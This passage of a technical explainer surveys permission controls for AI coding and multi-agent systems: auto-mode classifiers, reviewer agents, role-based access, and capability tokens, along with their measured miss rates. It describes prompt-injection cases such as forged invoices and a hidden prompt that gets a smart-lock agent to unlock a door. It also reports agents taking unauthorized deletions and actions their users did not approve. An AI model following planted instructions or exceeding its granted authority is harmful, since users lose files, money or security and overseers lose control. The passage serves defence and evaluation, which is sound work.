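Seventeen percent of 52 actions is only nine, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected cases that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent to the action, and there is no firm test for what a user meant.

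### Why most blocks can be false alarms

Dangerous calls are rare, which changes what these rates mean in practice. Assume that 10 of 10,000 calls are dangerous. This number is only an illustration, since nobody has published the real one. At the March rates, auto mode would produce

$$10 \times 0.83 \approx 8 \text{ correct blocks}, \qquad 9{,}990 \times 0.004 \approx 40 \text{ false ones}$$

and would miss about 2 dangerous calls. Only about one block in six would be correct, even though the classifier blocks just one harmless call in 250. The result depends heavily on the assumption:

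| Dangerous calls assumed per 10,000 | Correct blocks | False blocks | Misses | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 10 | 8 | 40 | 2 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 17 | 68% |

This is a good reason to return a refusal to the agent instead of stopping the session, since a false alarm then usually leads to only one extra attempt. It also makes a count of refusals weak evidence of safety. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of sessions at the technology company Gusto included a refusal, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But a classifier that mostly blocks harmless actions could produce the same figure.

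### Comparison with human approvers

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. Its main evidence was an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Auto mode alone stopped 800 commands, and the testers alone stopped 6.

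The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as they went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The difference is large, but the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may be more careful with their own files. The commands were also chosen to be obviously dangerous, whereas the March misses mostly depended on whether the user had agreed. Anthropic doesn't report how often either side wrongly refused a command. The experiment is good evidence that people who click through prompts are a weak check, but it doesn't show that the classifier is better than someone who reads each request. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is arguably a step back for users who do.

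Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, so auto mode may not explain the whole difference.

Two outside organisations tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository was public, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's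 latest models with auto mode off, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing agent for Codex handles only requests that would otherwise need a person's approval. These are mainly requests to leave Codex's sandbox, for instance to reach the network. Codex works without review inside the sandbox.

Trębacz and colleagues give an example of 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, so the reviewer had to check only 720. It refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3.

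The reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's classifier. It receives tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up itself, such as who owns a job the agent is about to cancel. But text planted in a tool's output can reach the reviewer too.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and missed 9.7%. This can't be compared directly with auto mode's 17% miss rate, because Anthropic's cases were real. The reviewer refused 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in the three main attack categories, and 90.2% when OpenAI included others, such as destructive deletions. OpenAI says most of the additional misses weren't serious.

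OpenAI found that the reviewer also approved 99.1% of the real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved. User approval is a weak standard if users approve nearly everything.

Trajectory Labs ran its 72 scenarios on Codex as well. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Full access also removes the sandbox, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reviewer's effect. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

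Codex handles refusals much as Claude Code does. It interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can approve one retry of one exact action, but the reviewer checks that retry too and may refuse it again. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review does not guarantee security. It also offers little protection against an agent that hides its intentions, since such an agent could do harm inside the sandbox, where actions are not reviewed.

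### An independent test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on ambiguous requests in April 2026. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many items they could refer to and how sensitive the environment was. For each request, an answer key listed the items the agent was allowed to change.

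The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 changes. Of these, 142 went beyond what the answer key allowed, and auto mode let 115 of them through, a false-negative rate of 81.0%. This is partly because the classifier never receives edits to project files, which made up 93 of the 253 changes. In this test, the records of jobs and stored files were project files, so an edit could do the same damage as a command. The classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorized changes among the 160 it received, and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% without any permission checks.

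These figures come from hard cases, because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side and made many of the requests vague. They warn against comparing the 81% with Anthropic's 17%, and their test can't measure how often auto mode fails in everyday use. The test also used simulated tools, a single agent model and one run per request. Another Claude model judged the actions, and a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44.

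Yang and colleagues repeated the 128 tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. The reviewers approved 54% of unauthorized actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. Each reviewer judged the actions of its own agent, so these rates aren't directly comparable.

Yang and colleagues found that for 132 of the 143 unauthorized actions, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. In one task, for example, the user asked for old files from a range of tickets to be deleted but didn't say whose files. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own. A reviewer could have stopped and asked, but it couldn't have found that limit by reading more carefully. The high miss rates on these tasks therefore reflect missing instructions at least as much as poor judgment.

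To test this, the researchers added a sentence to each request stating which items the agent could change, and put the same recorded actions to the reviewers again:

| Reviewer | Unauthorized actions approved, before and after | Authorized actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

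Replacing the reviewer with a stronger model from the same company didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer in the reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. On another set of tasks, false blocks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

Some errors remained even when the limits were clear. Codex's reviewer separately rates how well the user authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one run, it approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorized, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. A fixed rule could prevent this by sending every action with a low authorization rating to the user.

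The added sentence helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the agents repeated all the tasks with it, they proposed no unauthorized actions in 384 runs. But Yang and colleagues had taken these sentences from the answer key, so the limits they stated were correct and complete. A real user has to think of the limits in advance, and the researchers didn't test partial or mistaken ones.

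### Judging effects instead of commands

Clear limits help only if the reviewer can tell what an action will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the command `make clean` deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on the project's build file. A reviewer that reads only the command can't tell which it will delete.

The Caper system runs each command in a sandbox and records which files changed and which network connections the command attempted. It then gives a short report to a reviewing model. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

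With Caper, 6.7% of 682 coding tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% for the best of six other systems. On 102 tasks in which a tool called by the command caused the damage, the rates were 7.8% and 35.3%. Caper blocked only 1.0% of harmless versions of the same tasks. Auto mode was one of the six systems, but Wu and colleagues didn't use its usual classifier model, so its results don't show how the product performs.

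Caper can't rehearse a vendor payment, because its sandbox has no network connection. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Vorwerck interviewed an engineer at Gusto who checks each call by hand when working on live infrastructure, and a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health who doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people.

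A rule that requires a prompt takes effect before the classifier runs, so the finance department could have Claude Code ask the user before every payment run and leave the rest of the work to auto mode. The user would then see one prompt per batch and would be more likely to read it carefully than the fiftieth prompt of the day.

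## What do role-based permissions restrict?

Asking the user before every payment run still leaves the payment tool with an agent that might misuse it. Developers can also keep the tool away from every agent that doesn't need it, so that nobody has to judge those agents' payment requests. They usually do this with roles. "Role" can mean either a job title in an agent's prompt, such as "you are the reviewer", or a named set of permissions that software enforces.

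### Job titles and enforced roles

A job title influences what a model tries to do but doesn't limit what it can do. The subagent that deleted Matt Shumer's files in July 2026 had a reviewing role but could still run a deletion command. When a role is enforced, the software around the model withholds the deletion tool or refuses the call.

Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured how much this matters. They work for Skilder, a company that makes a system of enforced roles. In one test, a user first gets ordinary customer support, then demands that the agent delete some accounts, saying a manager has approved it verbally. They ran the test ten times on each of six models. A run counted as safe only if the agent deleted nothing and either refused the request or passed it on.

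When a single agent had every tool and the restrictions were only implied in the tools' descriptions, 58.3% of runs were safe. In a multi-agent system with a separate administrator agent, 95% were safe. All runs were safe when the coordinating agent could no longer call the administrator agent, and also when Skilder withheld the administrator role.

The improvement to 100% doesn't depend on Skilder's design, since an ordinary multi-agent system did just as well once it had no access to the dangerous tools. The researchers also used a simulated version of Skilder's permission layer. In Skilder, an agent can add roles during a conversation and keeps the ones it already has, so it is limited only by the list of roles available in that session.

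### Roles, operations and resources

*Role-based access control* is much older than language-model agents. David Ferraiolo, Janet Cugini and Richard Kuhn set out its features in 1995, and banks, hospitals and cloud services use it widely. An administrator gives permissions to roles and then assigns roles to people or, here, to agents. Each permission pairs an operation with a resource, such as "read" with "invoices". For an agent $a$, an operation $o$ and a resource $r$, the rule is

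$$\text{allow}(a,o,r) \iff (o,r) \in \text{permissions}(k)\ \text{ for at least one role } k \in \text{roles}(a)$$

One matching role is enough, so an extra role can only add permissions. For the vendor payments, the roles could look like this:

| Resource | Invoice agent | Drafting agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices and delivery records | read | none | none |
| Purchase orders | read | read | none |
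| Vendor file | none | read | none |
| Payment batches | none | create, read | read |
| Approval records | none | none | read |
| Payment tool | none | none | use |

Only the user can create approval records. If a forged invoice leads the invoice agent to try to send money, the software refuses the call because no role permits it.

But if the invoice agent prompts the payment agent to send the money, the software allows the call because it comes from an agent whose role includes payments. The table also doesn't limit which vendors the payment agent may pay, how much, or when.

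### Separation of duties

*Separation of duties* means that nobody can complete a sensitive transaction alone. Suppose the company adds an approval agent for batches under €500. An administrator can make sure that no agent holds both the drafting and approving roles. Alternatively, the software can record which agent drafted each batch and reject that agent's approval.

Among people, this works because a second person has to make the same mistake or join in the fraud. Two agents may share a mistake much more easily. The chance that a false invoice passes both is

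$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{drafter misses}) \times P(\text{approver misses} \mid \text{drafter missed})$$

In a hypothetical system where each agent misses 10% of false invoices, 1% would get past both if their errors were independent. If the approval agent missed half of the invoices that the drafting agent missed, 5% would get past both. If it missed all of them, 10% would, the same as with the drafting agent alone.

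Two agents running the same model may well misread the same invoice in the same way. This risk is easy to overlook in Claude Code, where a subagent runs on the same model as the conversation that starts it unless someone chooses another, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. To make shared errors less likely, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, recommend giving an automated verifier a different model, prompt or persona. This is design advice, not a test result, and a different model can still reach the wrong conclusion if it reads the same false summary. The approval agent would be more independent if it opened the vendor file itself. Quorum rules, which require several approvals, have the same weakness if all the approvers share a model or a source.

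Agents can also combine permissions that an administrator has separated. If one agent can read suppliers' bank details and another can email outsiders, neither can leak the details alone, but the first can send them to the second, which can then email them out. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) therefore proposes checking during design how the permissions of a company's agents combine, and adding approvals where a combination is dangerous.

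Numerical limits on individual agents can also add up to more than the user wants. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who wants one item and a system that starts two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one. Both agents stay within their limits, but the user gets two items. To prevent this, the system needs one shared count, and each agent has to reserve an item before buying it. Checking the count and reserving the item must happen as one indivisible step, or both agents could reserve the last one.

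### Permissions for a single step

A fixed role mostly restricts which tools an agent sees. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists this among five things that developers can limit. The other four are calls the current step doesn't need, the values in a call, the amount of data returned to the model, and the authority a subagent receives. For example, a payment agent may need its tool for only a few minutes after the user approves a batch, but its role includes the tool all day.

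Del Rosario and colleagues describe a way to limit agents' tools step by step. A planning model writes the whole plan before any agent reads outside material, and names the one tool each step requires. The software then creates a temporary agent for each step with only that tool. In a plan to add up some costs and email the total, the agent doing the sum has a calculator but no way to send email, so it can't follow an instruction in a document to email someone.

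This protection depends on the plan. If the planning model revises the plan after a step fails, it may do so after reading outside material, and a planted instruction could add a tool to a later step. Del Rosario and colleagues suggest using an enforced role as an upper limit, so that an agent may use only the tools in both lists:

$$\text{tools available} = \text{tools in the role} \cap \text{tools for the step}$$

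An agent whose role only allows reading then can't send anything, even if the plan tells it to.

Conversations are harder to divide into steps, because the user can ask for something new at any time. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a user who asks an agent to comment on a GitLab issue and then to summarise it, which requires different permissions. The system can clear the agent's memory before working out the new permissions, which is safe but discards useful context. If it keeps the memory, it has to choose the new permissions when the model's input already includes text from outsiders.

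### Attributes and resource hierarchies

*Attribute-based access control* allows or blocks an action based on properties of the agent, the resource and the request. A rule could allow a payment if the agent comes from a verified source and the vendor's account has been on file for at least 30 days. The rule applies to new vendors without anyone editing a role, provided that the date on file is right. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework of this kind that developers can add to an existing agent by changing about ten lines of code.

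Permissions can also follow the structure of the data. In AC4A, a system by Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, each application arranges its resources in a tree. A calendar has years, which contain months, which contain days. A permission consists of a place in the tree and an action such as "read" or "create", and it covers everything below that place. When an agent makes a call, the application works out which permissions the call needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted and allows the call only if nothing remains. If an agent that may read June asks for June and July, the calculation is

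```
needed      read 2026/June, read 2026/July
granted     read 2026/June
remaining   read 2026/July   ->  refuse
```

The user then sees which permission is missing and can decide whether to grant it. In a demonstration with Outlook Calendar, an agent with permission to read June's events could not read July's or create an event on 29 June. The same permissions also worked for an agent using a browser, because AC4A covered the forbidden parts of the page before the agent saw them.

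For the vendor payments, the tree could contain batches and the payments within them. Permission to pay batch 52 would then cover every payment in that batch and none in batch 53. But AC4A can't compare amounts, so a rule such as "only below €10,000" needs a separate branch of the tree or a separate validator. Permissions also last until someone removes them, so if a user lets an agent change one event, the agent can later use the same permission to delete another on that day.

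Sharma and Grossman consider mistakes in matching calls to permissions the most serious practical limitation of AC4A, because they can block legitimate work or let a forbidden call through. Their sample code for a calendar, for example, searches the name of each call for words like "create" or "update" and treats every other call as reading. If the calendar had a call named "delete_event", an agent with permission to read could use it. Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a game and a flight booking, but reported no error rate for either.

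### When a trusted agent acts for an untrusted one

Role-based permissions apply to the agent that makes the call, so they don't stop a confused deputy. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, demonstrate this in a simulated smart home. The user installs a search agent from an outside developer, with a hidden prompt that instructs it to ask for the front door to be unlocked before every search. The search agent can't access the lock, but it can message the other agents. When the user runs a search, it broadcasts a request for help unlocking the door, and the smart-lock agent unlocks it. A role check allows this because the smart-lock agent's role permits it to unlock the door.

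Their defence, SEAgent, uses attributes and also keeps a graph of who influenced whom, much as PCAS does:

1. Before the system starts, someone labels each agent as trusted or unverified, and each tool by properties such as how sensitive it is. Here, the search agent is unverified and the unlocking tool is highly sensitive.
2. During the run, the arrows in the graph lead from the user to the search agent, then to the lock agent, then to the unlocking tool.
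3. Before the tool runs, SEAgent looks for forbidden paths. One rule denies any call to a tool above low sensitivity if the path to it passes through an unverified agent, however many agents come in between.

The path matches this rule, so the door stays locked. If the user asks the lock agent directly, the path contains no unverified agent and the door opens.

Ji, Wu and colleagues tested SEAgent against planted instructions using two prompt-injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. No attacks succeeded against SEAgent on either benchmark, while 39.14% succeeded against an unprotected agent on AgentDojo. The researchers found no large benchmark for the attack through a second agent, so they relied on the smart-lock case.

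The researchers measured false alarms on harmless tasks from API-Bank, a separate benchmark. There were none on tasks with one or two tools and two on tasks with three or more, a rate of 5.13%. In both cases, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The researchers say that labelling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent these alarms. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so that label would also let through the kind of planted instructions the rule is meant to block.

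The low rate may not carry over to other work. One of SEAgent's rules blocks sensitive actions that follow from unverified outside material, so it could block every vendor payment, as a similar rule in PCAS would. The tests on multi-agent travel and mortgage tasks don't show whether the rate would hold, because the researchers left out the labels and rules there and measured only task success and running costs. With SEAgent, the share of correct tool calls also fell from 79% to 71% on the API-Bank tasks with two tools, although it rose slightly on the other tasks.

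### Limiting a subagent's tools in current products

Claude Code lets developers limit each subagent's tools in the file that defines it. A definition of the invoice agent could begin like this:

```
name: invoice-agent
description: Compares invoices with purchase orders and delivery records
tools: Read, Grep, Glob
```

The three tools read files, search their text and find them by name. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* explains that a tool missing from the list isn't in the subagent's session at all, so the subagent works without it and no permission prompt appears. A second field, `disallowedTools`, removes tools. The result depends on which fields the developer sets:

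| Fields set | Tools the subagent gets |
|---|---|
| Neither | Every tool available to subagents |
| `tools` only | The listed tools |
| `disallowedTools` only | Every available tool except the listed ones |
| Both | The tools in `tools`, minus those in `disallowedTools` |

By default, a Claude Code subagent gets nearly all the tools the main conversation has. Claude Code withholds a few from every subagent, including the one for asking the user a question. An ordinary subagent may not receive the user's instructions about the tools it gets, but the session's permission rules still apply to each of its calls.

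These settings can restrict less than a developer expects. One of Anthropic's example subagents, "no-writes", lacks the two tools for writing and editing files but keeps Bash, the tool for running shell commands. It could still change files through a shell command unless another rule blocked the command. Claude Code also ignores field names it doesn't recognise, so a developer who writes `disallowed_tools` instead of `disallowedTools` gets a subagent with no tools removed and no error message.

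The lists also name tools, not files, so under the definition above the invoice agent could read the vendor file as well as the invoices. A rule in the session's settings can block the vendor file, but the rule would also apply to the drafting agent. To block the file for only one of them, a developer can attach a hook to that subagent that checks the file path before each tool call.

Kiro, AWS's coding agent, also lets developers set tools and approval requirements for each subagent. In CrewAI, a framework for building multi-agent systems, developers can list tools for each agent and each task. According to Del Rosario and colleagues, a task's list replaces the agent's list, but a task without a list inherits all of the agent's tools. In both Claude Code and CrewAI, tool access is broad unless a developer narrows it. This matters more when agents start other agents, which may inherit the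 same broad access unless a mechanism such as a capability token passes a narrower limit along with the task.

### What tight and broad roles cost

An agent with a tight role fails or interrupts the user when it needs a permission that nobody expected it to need. Agents may also fail to obtain a role that is available to them. In the tests by Stettler and colleagues, Qwen 3.5 and Ministral 3 often didn't complete the steps for getting a role, even for ordinary support work. No forbidden action ran, but the tasks failed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging these systems by the calls they wrongly refuse and the burden they put on users, as well as by the attacks they stop.

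Users who face too many refusals tend to widen the permissions. SEAgent can ask the user about a suspicious action, and the user can choose to allow the same pattern permanently. AC4A has a mode in which a model writes the missing permission and activates it without asking anyone. Sharma and Grossman say this mode offers no security beyond a record of what the agent added.

A payment agent whose role is too broad may prepare hundreds of batches without misusing its tool, so the company will see no sign of the problem until something goes wrong. If the agent then misreads "ready" as "approved", its role determines whether it can pay one batch or every vendor on file.

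Before widening a role, a system can look for another way to do the task. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that can either analyse approved records locally or send a larger set to an outside service. The outside service may need every permission in its plan, yet the task itself doesn't, because the local plan is good enough. If $A(\pi)$ stands for the permissions that a plan $\pi$ requires and $G$ for those already granted, the agent should look among the adequate plans for one with

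$$A(\pi) \subseteq G$$

Zhou and Zhang suggest that an agent should ask for more access only if it finds no plan that works with the access it has, and then only for a specific addition. Since an agent often can't choose a plan before looking around, they also suggest first granting it limited access to explore. In a finance department, for example, the agents could have read access to invoices and orders from the start, while the payment agent would get its payment tool only after the user approves a batch, and only for that batch.

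## How is authority passed down a chain of agents?

The finance department needs a credential that lets the payment agent pay one approved batch and nothing else. Most web credentials are *bearer tokens*, strings of characters that work for anyone who presents them.

Suppose the user's token for the finance system allows reading invoices, editing the vendor file and sending payments. The coordinating agent could give each subagent a copy. The invoice agent, which reads documents from outsiders, could then send payments too. The finance system couldn't identify which agent had made a call, because every call would carry the user's token. If one copy leaked, the user would have to cancel the token for all the agents. A subagent that kept its copy could also keep using it after the task ended.

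Giving an agent more access than it needs also makes ordinary mistakes worse. In Joey Kudish's case, which Ticong reported, the faulty path did damage only because the subagent could reach his whole home directory.

The alternative is to give each agent a *capability token*, an unforgeable credential that states what its holder may do. Under a rule called *attenuation*, an agent that delegates part of its task can pass on only a token with the same authority or less.

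### Exchanging a token for a narrower one

*RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a procedure called token exchange for passing on authority in OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" buttons. A service sends the token it has received to an authorization server, which issues tokens, and asks for a new one for the next step. The new token can grant narrower access and be short-lived, lasting one minute in one of the RFC's examples.

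The new token can support either impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, the agent is indistinguishable from the user. With delegation, the token identifies the user and the agent acting for them, and it can also list the agents that acted earlier. However, under the standard, services must treat the earlier agents as "informational only" and ignore them when deciding on access. If the invoice agent is found to be compromised, a payment service that follows the standard can't refuse a payment just because that agent is listed as one of the earlier agents.

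Token exchange also doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. It doesn't link the two tokens either, so cancelling the coordinating agent's token cancels the drafting agent's only if the developers have built that in.

Engineers are still working on standards for longer chains. According to *AI Identity* (2026), as of April 2026 no production-ready standard let every service along a chain trace a request back to the person who started it.

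*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, June 2026) proposes six ways to record and check such a chain, but it is still a draft.

### Tokens that the holder can narrow

*AIP* (2026) points out that only the authorization server can narrow an OAuth token, so an agent has to contact that server before each delegation. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that its holder can narrow without contacting the server. A macaroon is a bearer token with a list of conditions, called caveats, such as "only batch 52" or "only before 15:00". A request must satisfy all of them.

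The design relies on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key or work out the key from the code. The service that will eventually receive the request, here the finance system, has a secret key $K$. It computes the first code from the token's identifier, and each new caveat produces a new code, with the previous code as the key:

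$$s_0 = \text{HMAC}(K, \text{identifier}), \qquad s_i = \text{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, \text{caveat}_i)$$

The token contains the identifier, the caveats and only the last code. An agent with a token ending in $s_2$ can add a third caveat, because $s_2$ is the key for computing $s_3$. It can't remove the second caveat, because it would need $s_1$, which isn't in the token. When a request arrives, the finance system starts from $K$, recomputes the codes and compares the last one with the code in the token.

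A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service. For the vendor payments, it could require proof from the approval system that the user has approved batch 52. The payment agent could then hold its token from the start of the task but couldn't use it until the user approved the batch.

Only the service with the secret key can check an ordinary macaroon, which is awkward when a chain of agents crosses several companies. Google DeepMind has proposed macaroon-based tokens for AI agents, but according to *AIP*, the proposal had no published protocol or working implementation as of March 2026.

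### A drafting token through two hops

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo et al., 2026) describes a reference monitor that applies attenuation to agents. Each agent has only an identifier for its token, and the monitor stores the token's contents in a table that the agents can't edit.

In the vendor-payment example, the user's request to prepare batch 52 gives the coordinating agent a first token. The coordinating agent delegates the drafting, and the drafting agent delegates the layout of the batch to a formatting agent. The tokens could look like this:

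| | Coordinating agent | Drafting agent | Formatting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | payments/batch-52 | payments/batch-52/draft | payments/batch-52/draft/format |
| Data | invoices, invoice results, purchase orders, vendor file | invoice results, purchase orders, vendor file | invoice results, vendor file |
| Operations | read, write | read, write | write |
| Destinations | batch store, user | batch store | batch store |
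| Further hops | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Expires | 17:00 | 15:00 | 14:15 |

The expiry times are an addition, because DelegateGuard's implementation leaves them out. For the rest, the monitor creates a child token $c$ from a parent token $p$ only if

$$\text{purpose}_c \preceq \text{purpose}_p,\quad \text{data}_c \subseteq \text{data}_p,\quad \text{operations}_c \subseteq \text{operations}_p,$$
$$\text{destinations}_c \subseteq \text{destinations}_p,\quad \text{hops}_c < \text{hops}_p$$

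The symbol $\preceq$ means the child's purpose is the same as the parent's or part of it. The parent token must also be active and have at least one hop left.

Now suppose that a forged line from an invoice reaches the drafting agent and persuades it to have the formatting agent send a copy of the batch to an outside address. The drafting agent requests a token with that address among the destinations:

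```
parent's destinations    batch store
requested destinations   batch store, outside address
not covered              outside address   ->  refuse
```

The monitor rejects the request before the formatting agent starts. A request for the operation "pay" would fail in the same way. No agent further down this chain can get permission to pay, because the first token doesn't include it. Once the user approves the batch, the payment agent needs a separate token.

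### The condition for each action

A valid token doesn't mean that every action its holder proposes is allowed. Each time an agent tries to move data, DelegateGuard compares the action $a$ with the agent's token $c$ and permits it only if all six parts of this condition hold:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{agent}(a) &= \text{holder}(c)\\
\text{purpose}(a) &\preceq \text{purpose}(c)\\
\text{operation}(a) &\in \text{operations}(c)\\
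\text{labels}(a) &\subseteq \text{labels}(c)\\
\text{destination}(a) &\in \text{destinations}(c)\\
\text{activeLineage}(c) &= \text{true}
\end{aligned}$$

- The holder must be the agent that proposes the action. If the formatting agent gets hold of the drafting agent's identifier, it still can't use that token.
- The purpose must fall within the token's purpose, so a token for batch 52 doesn't cover work on batch 53. The monitor only compares text, and it has no way to tell whether an action really serves the purpose attached to it.
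- The operation must be on the token's list. The formatting agent may write but not pay.
- The labels describe the data that the action moves. The software that fetches the data is supposed to attach them, for example by marking account numbers as coming from the vendor file. All of them must be on the token's list.
- The destination must be one that the token allows, which here means the batch store.
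- An active lineage means that nobody has revoked this token or any token above it. If the user cancels the task while the formatting agent is waiting in a queue, the monitor will refuse whatever it tries to do afterwards.

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the monitor on five office workflows with planted instructions, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The monitor reduced the number of attacked runs that leaked data from 38 of 45 to 9, and the agents completed all 45 harmless runs with it in place. All nine leaks were in a code-review task in which the agent was supposed to post a public comment and included the secret in it.

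In a separate set of 26 attacks, DelegateGuard and a simple list of allowed destinations each let three through. They differed on ten other cases, all of which the list permitted and DelegateGuard refused. In five, an agent tried to act after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five, it tried to send the wrong data to an allowed destination. The researchers wrote these cases to violate specific parts of the condition, so the result confirms that the software applies its rules but doesn't show how often such attacks occur.

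### Binding, expiry and revocation

Anyone who steals a bearer token can use it, so several designs bind each token to its holder. The holder must prove it has a private key whenever it presents the token, which someone who copied only the token can't do. This doesn't protect against prompt injection, because an agent that follows a planted instruction is still the rightful holder and can provide the proof.

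The key also has to stay out of the text that the model reads and writes, or an attacker could get the model to reveal it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes a separate wallet program that sends the proof directly to the verifier, and the agent receives only the pass-or-fail result.

Expiry limits how long anyone can misuse a token. But a five-minute payment token will expire if the user takes an hour to read the batch, so the system should issue the token after the user approves the batch.

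Revocation is harder, because a service that checks tokens without contacting another system can't detect that a user has cancelled one. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* calls revocation in this case "extremely hard or even impossible". It suggests making tokens expire after about five minutes, so that agents must renew them and a cancelled token soon stops working. Alternatively, the service can check with a central system before every action that the token is still valid. Cancellation then takes effect sooner, but the checks add a delay, and the agents can't work if the central system is down.

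### Verifying a chain with AgentCap

*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses signed tokens that last seconds and allow a fixed number of calls. In its sample banking policy, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. An agent can delegate its token within the same session, which creates a child token for the same action and resource. The child token can't last longer or allow more calls than its parent, and it must allow fewer further delegations.

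Before a call reaches the tool, a gateway verifies the whole chain, starting with the agent that wants to act:

1. It checks the signature of the agent that delegated the token. The signature covers every other field, so any later change would invalidate it.
2. It compares the token's limits with a copy of the parent's limits, saved at the moment of delegation.
3. It checks that nobody has revoked the token.
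4. It moves up to the parent and repeats these checks until it reaches the first token.
5. It checks that the first token carries the signature of the policy engine, the component that issues tokens.

The gateway also checks that the token belongs to the agent presenting it, hasn't expired, has calls left and matches the requested action and resource. If any step fails, the gateway refuses the call. It repeats the whole process for every call because someone may have revoked a token since the last one. For a chain of three levels, this takes a median of 0.15 milliseconds.

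An AgentCap token keeps the same action and resource when it is delegated, so a token for all payment batches can't be narrowed to batch 52. The policy has to be specific from the start. The attenuation rule compares each child only with its parent, so two children could together exceed the parent's limit unless they draw on a shared count, like the two purchasing agents that Zhou and Zhang describe.

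In addition to the chain of delegation, AgentCap checks where important values came from. Its policy engine does this before issuing a token, and refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted material. On AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced the success rate of attacks from 45.6% to 5.1% for GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero for GPT-5.4. It also reduced the share of harmless tasks the agents completed, by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4. Agents in AgentDojo work alone, so these results provide little evidence about delegation. That evidence comes from the researchers' own scenarios, in which AgentCap refused all nine attempts to widen or reuse delegated authority.

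### What common frameworks provide

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined whether popular software for building agents offers this kind of protection. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling what agents may do, so they have a commercial interest in finding gaps. They derive eight requirements from a demanding but reasonable standard, that an agent must not be able to exceed the authority it was given even if an attacker completely controls what the model writes.

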